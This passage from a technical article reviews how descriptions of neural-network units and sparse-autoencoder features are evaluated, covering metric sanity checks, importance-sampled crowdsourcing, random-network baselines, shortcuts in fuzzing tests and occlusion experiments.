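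"Animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, so recall can't detect a description that is too broad. Precision can't detect one that is too narrow, since "dog" and "cat" both score perfectly. Only IoU identifies "pet" as the best description. Crowd workers who look only at top-activating images measure recall, so they would accept "animal" for this unit.

### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks. In the missing-labels check, they randomly removed half of the positive labels for a unit's best description, which made the concept too narrow. In the extra-labels check, they added positive labels to random images until the number of positive labels doubled, which made the concept too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the checks on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match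 a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in every version.

Only five of the 18 metrics passed. The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
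| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, on top-activating and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

Most failures occur because concepts are rare. AUC is the probability that a random image activating the unit fits the description better than a random image that doesn't activate it, with ties counting as half. Suppose a unit is active for one image in 1,000 and its description fits those images perfectly. If the number of images labeled as fitting the description then doubles, the description also fits one in 999 inactive images. AUC falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

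This matters for the two rankings because Oikarinen and colleagues classify the human forced-choice test as closely related to AUC. A participant who mistook the pet unit for an animal unit would still answer correctly whenever the weakly activating image showed no animal. High accuracy therefore shows that people have roughly the right idea about a unit, but that idea may be much too broad.

Network Dissection's metric, IoU, passes the checks, but its detector count discards much of the benefit because a unit with an IoU of 0.05 adds as much to the count as one with an IoU of 0.5. Passing the checks is also only a minimum requirement. The researchers further tested the metrics on units whose correct description is known, mostly from networks' final layers, and measured how reliably each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where guessing gives about 0 and a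 perfect metric gives 1, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation probably did better than IoU because it uses the full activation values instead of dividing them into high and low. The researchers acknowledge that units in hidden layers may behave differently.

### Asking people about the whole activation range

Correlation is a good metric, but measuring it with human raters is expensive because they have to check each image for the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people check each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost about $600 for one description of one unit. They reduced this cost to $0.72 in their crowdsourced study.

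Their main saving came from choosing which images to show. A typical ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the photographs, so a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none of them. The researchers instead sampled more heavily from images expected to contribute most to the correlation. If *ā* and *c̄* are the two lists after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the correlation over *n* images is

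ρ = (1/*n*) Σ *ā*ᵢ*c̄*ᵢ

Images matter most when the product *ā*ᵢ*c̄*ᵢ is large, such as when an image contains the concept and activates the unit strongly. Nobody knows *c* in advance, so the researchers used estimates from SigLIP. To avoid bias, they weighted each sampled image by 1/(*nq*ᵢ), where *q*ᵢ is its probability of selection. An image 30 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counted one thirtieth as much. This method, called importance sampling, needed about one thirtieth as many images for the same accuracy.

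Crowd workers also made mistakes, giving the wrong answer 13% of the time in a trial. If 50 of 50,000 photographs belonged to a class, one worker who labelled them all would produce about 6,500 false "yes" answers and only 43 or 44 correct ones. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. Two "yes" answers raise a prior of 1% to only 31%, but they raise a prior of 50% from SigLIP to 98%. Using SigLIP's priors reduced the number of answers needed by another factor of five.

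Together, the two savings cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. Having three people label every image would have cost about $600,000. The study covered 1,000 descriptions, one from each of five methods for 100 units in each of two networks. Two workers judged each of 90 images for every description. The methods were Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA and INVERT, which uses the names of dataset classes and broader groups of classes. The table shows the average correlations with a uniform prior of 1% and with SigLIP's priors.

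| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, uniform prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear Explanations had the best score in every column. The researchers think this is because it was the only method fitted to the whole activation range. Since its descriptions also came from SigLIP, the uniform prior gives a fairer comparison. With that prior, it leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.028 in both networks, which is less than two standard errors in either, so the result is not decisive.

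Even the winner's descriptions predict little of the units' activation. At a correlation of 0.2, a description accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation, whereas people in forced-choice tests are right about 80% of the time. The two results are compatible because the forced-choice tests use only the extremes of the activation range and show people example images rather than a few words. Workers' mistakes also lower the correlations, and each description was limited to a single concept or piece of text. A low score may therefore reflect a poor description rather than an uninterpretable unit.

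### Trained and untrained networks

If a score reflects what a network has learned, it should be lower for an untrained network. Network Dissection appears to meet this requirement for objects and parts, since detectors for them emerged in AlexNet only as training went on. Colours are less reliable evidence of learning, because the descriptions that La Rosa and colleagues obtained for untrained networks were typically lists of colours.

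The MIS separates trained from untrained networks less clearly. Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through training, and it scored well above chance before training began. Its early layers didn't improve during the first pass through the images, so the MIS couldn't be used to tell random filters from partly trained ones in those layers.

This isn't necessarily a mistake in the MIS. A random filter can respond consistently to blue, and people can predict such a unit's activations whether or not training produced it. Researchers make a mistake when they treat predictability as evidence that the network learned the response.

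Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another used the weights from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of its usual word representations, so that the same word had a different representation each time it appeared.

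A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. In a test called fuzzing, it then saw excerpts with some tokens (words or parts of words) marked and judged from the description whether the marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at most layers, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the two versions was clearer in the smallest model.

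The features themselves differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but it generally stayed lower in the random models, where features remained tied to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe and predict, which explains how they can score well without any learning. The control did badly because no token had a stable representation for a feature to respond to.

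The researchers suggest that text itself contains sparse structure, which a random network may preserve or amplify. Photographs also have structure, such as large areas of one colour, so a similar effect could explain the untrained ResNet-50's score. But the experiment used autoencoder features in language models, and the MIS compares images rather than testing descriptions. The experiment is a good reason to give every vision score an untrained baseline, but it is not evidence that existing scores for vision networks are wrong.

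### Shortcuts in the scoring data

A high score can also come from the way researchers build the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features of language models. In each excerpt that activates a feature, the program that builds the tests marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest. In excerpts that don't activate the feature, it marks a fixed number of random tokens, equal to the average count of active tokens in the activating excerpts, rounded up. That count includes tokens too weakly active to be marked in the activating excerpts, so the excerpts that don't activate the feature tend to have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

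This makes it possible to score well by counting marks. For 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small, a rule that used neither the description nor the text reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. The rule was to answer "yes" whenever the number of marks differed from the fixed number, which had to be known in advance. A second rule, which used only the marks visible in a test, scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

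Other tests had different shortcuts. Neuronpedia's excerpts are usually centred on the token that activates the feature most. Always predicting high activation for the middle token and none elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. When Chen cut new excerpts at random positions, the same strategy gave a correlation of 0.003.

A scoring model doesn't necessarily use a shortcut that is available to it. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that both kinds of excerpt had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of one of the language models changed by only 0.001. On the randomly cut excerpts, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 from the real descriptions and 0.013 from shuffled ones, so it must have used the descriptions' content.

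Chen didn't find that shortcuts had put features in the wrong order, but the test for this was weak. When Chen added a position shortcut for about half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 attempts. Published rankings may be right, but absolute scores are weak evidence of how good the descriptions are unless they are reported with a baseline that ignores the descriptions.

Vision researchers could apply the same idea to the MIS by replacing a unit's strongly activating references with another unit's and keeping the weakly activating ones. The resulting score would show how much elimination contributes. Colin and colleagues measured this only with people.

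### Covering part of an image

People may be able to pick the image that activates a unit without knowing which part of it matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on 18 GoogLeNet units. They took a photograph that activated a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

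There were five groups of 50 crowd workers. The first saw nine synthetic images as references, the second saw nine photographs, and the third saw a mixture. The fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the part that mattered most, and the fifth saw no references.

The group without references was right 60% of the time. The other groups were right 66% to 68% of the time, with no significant differences between them. Even the blurred photographs, which marked the important part, gave no clear advantage. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

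Two simple rules explain much of the accuracy. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area. The references raised accuracy by about 7 points out of a possible 40. In the original forced-choice test on GoogLeNet, photographs raised accuracy from near chance to 92%, about 42 points out of a possible 50.

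This large difference suggests that people can recognise the kind of image a unit responds to without knowing what in the image causes the response. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so people cannot tell from photographs of dogs which of the two the unit responds to. But the covering test is also harder for reasons that have little to do with understanding the unit. A fixed square may miss part of the important area or hide something else, and for some photographs the two copies had similar activations. People did better when the activations differed more.

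The result also depends on where researchers put the squares. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used a very similar test to evaluate a new way of making synthetic images. In a pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no references were right in 83% of trials. Without that group, a raw score of 83% might have looked like good evidence of understanding.

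### A unit's effect on the rest of the network

The covering test changes the image, but it still asks only what activates a unit. It doesn't test what the unit's activation then does. Oikarinen and colleagues separate these questions by dividing the network at the unit's layer. If *z* is the unit's activation for image *x*, and *r* stands for the activations of all the other units in the layer, then

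output = *g*(*z*, *r*)

where *g* is the rest of the network. An input-based description explains how *x* determines *z*. An output-based description explains how changing *z* changes the output. The researchers consider both equally important and think that a unit may need a different description for each.

For example, suppose two units have identical activations and respond only to snow, but later layers use one as evidence for a ski resort and the other as evidence against a beach. Both units would have the same IoU, MIS and correlation with the word "snow". The effect of *z* can also depend on *r*. If several units indicate snow, changing one of them may hardly affect the output. Experiments that remove units, like those on AlexNet and VGG-16, can reveal such differences, but none of the scores for predicting activations measures them.

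An average that weights all units equally can also make a sparse autoencoder look easier to interpret than the activations researchers will encounter. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each feature's dominance, which is its share of the total activation for an input. In hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation, although each autoencoder had thousands of features. The most dominant features also tended to be less interpretable than the rest, and an equal average gives them no extra weight. Weighting features by dominance would correct this, but a feature can supply much of a layer's activation and still have little effect on the output.
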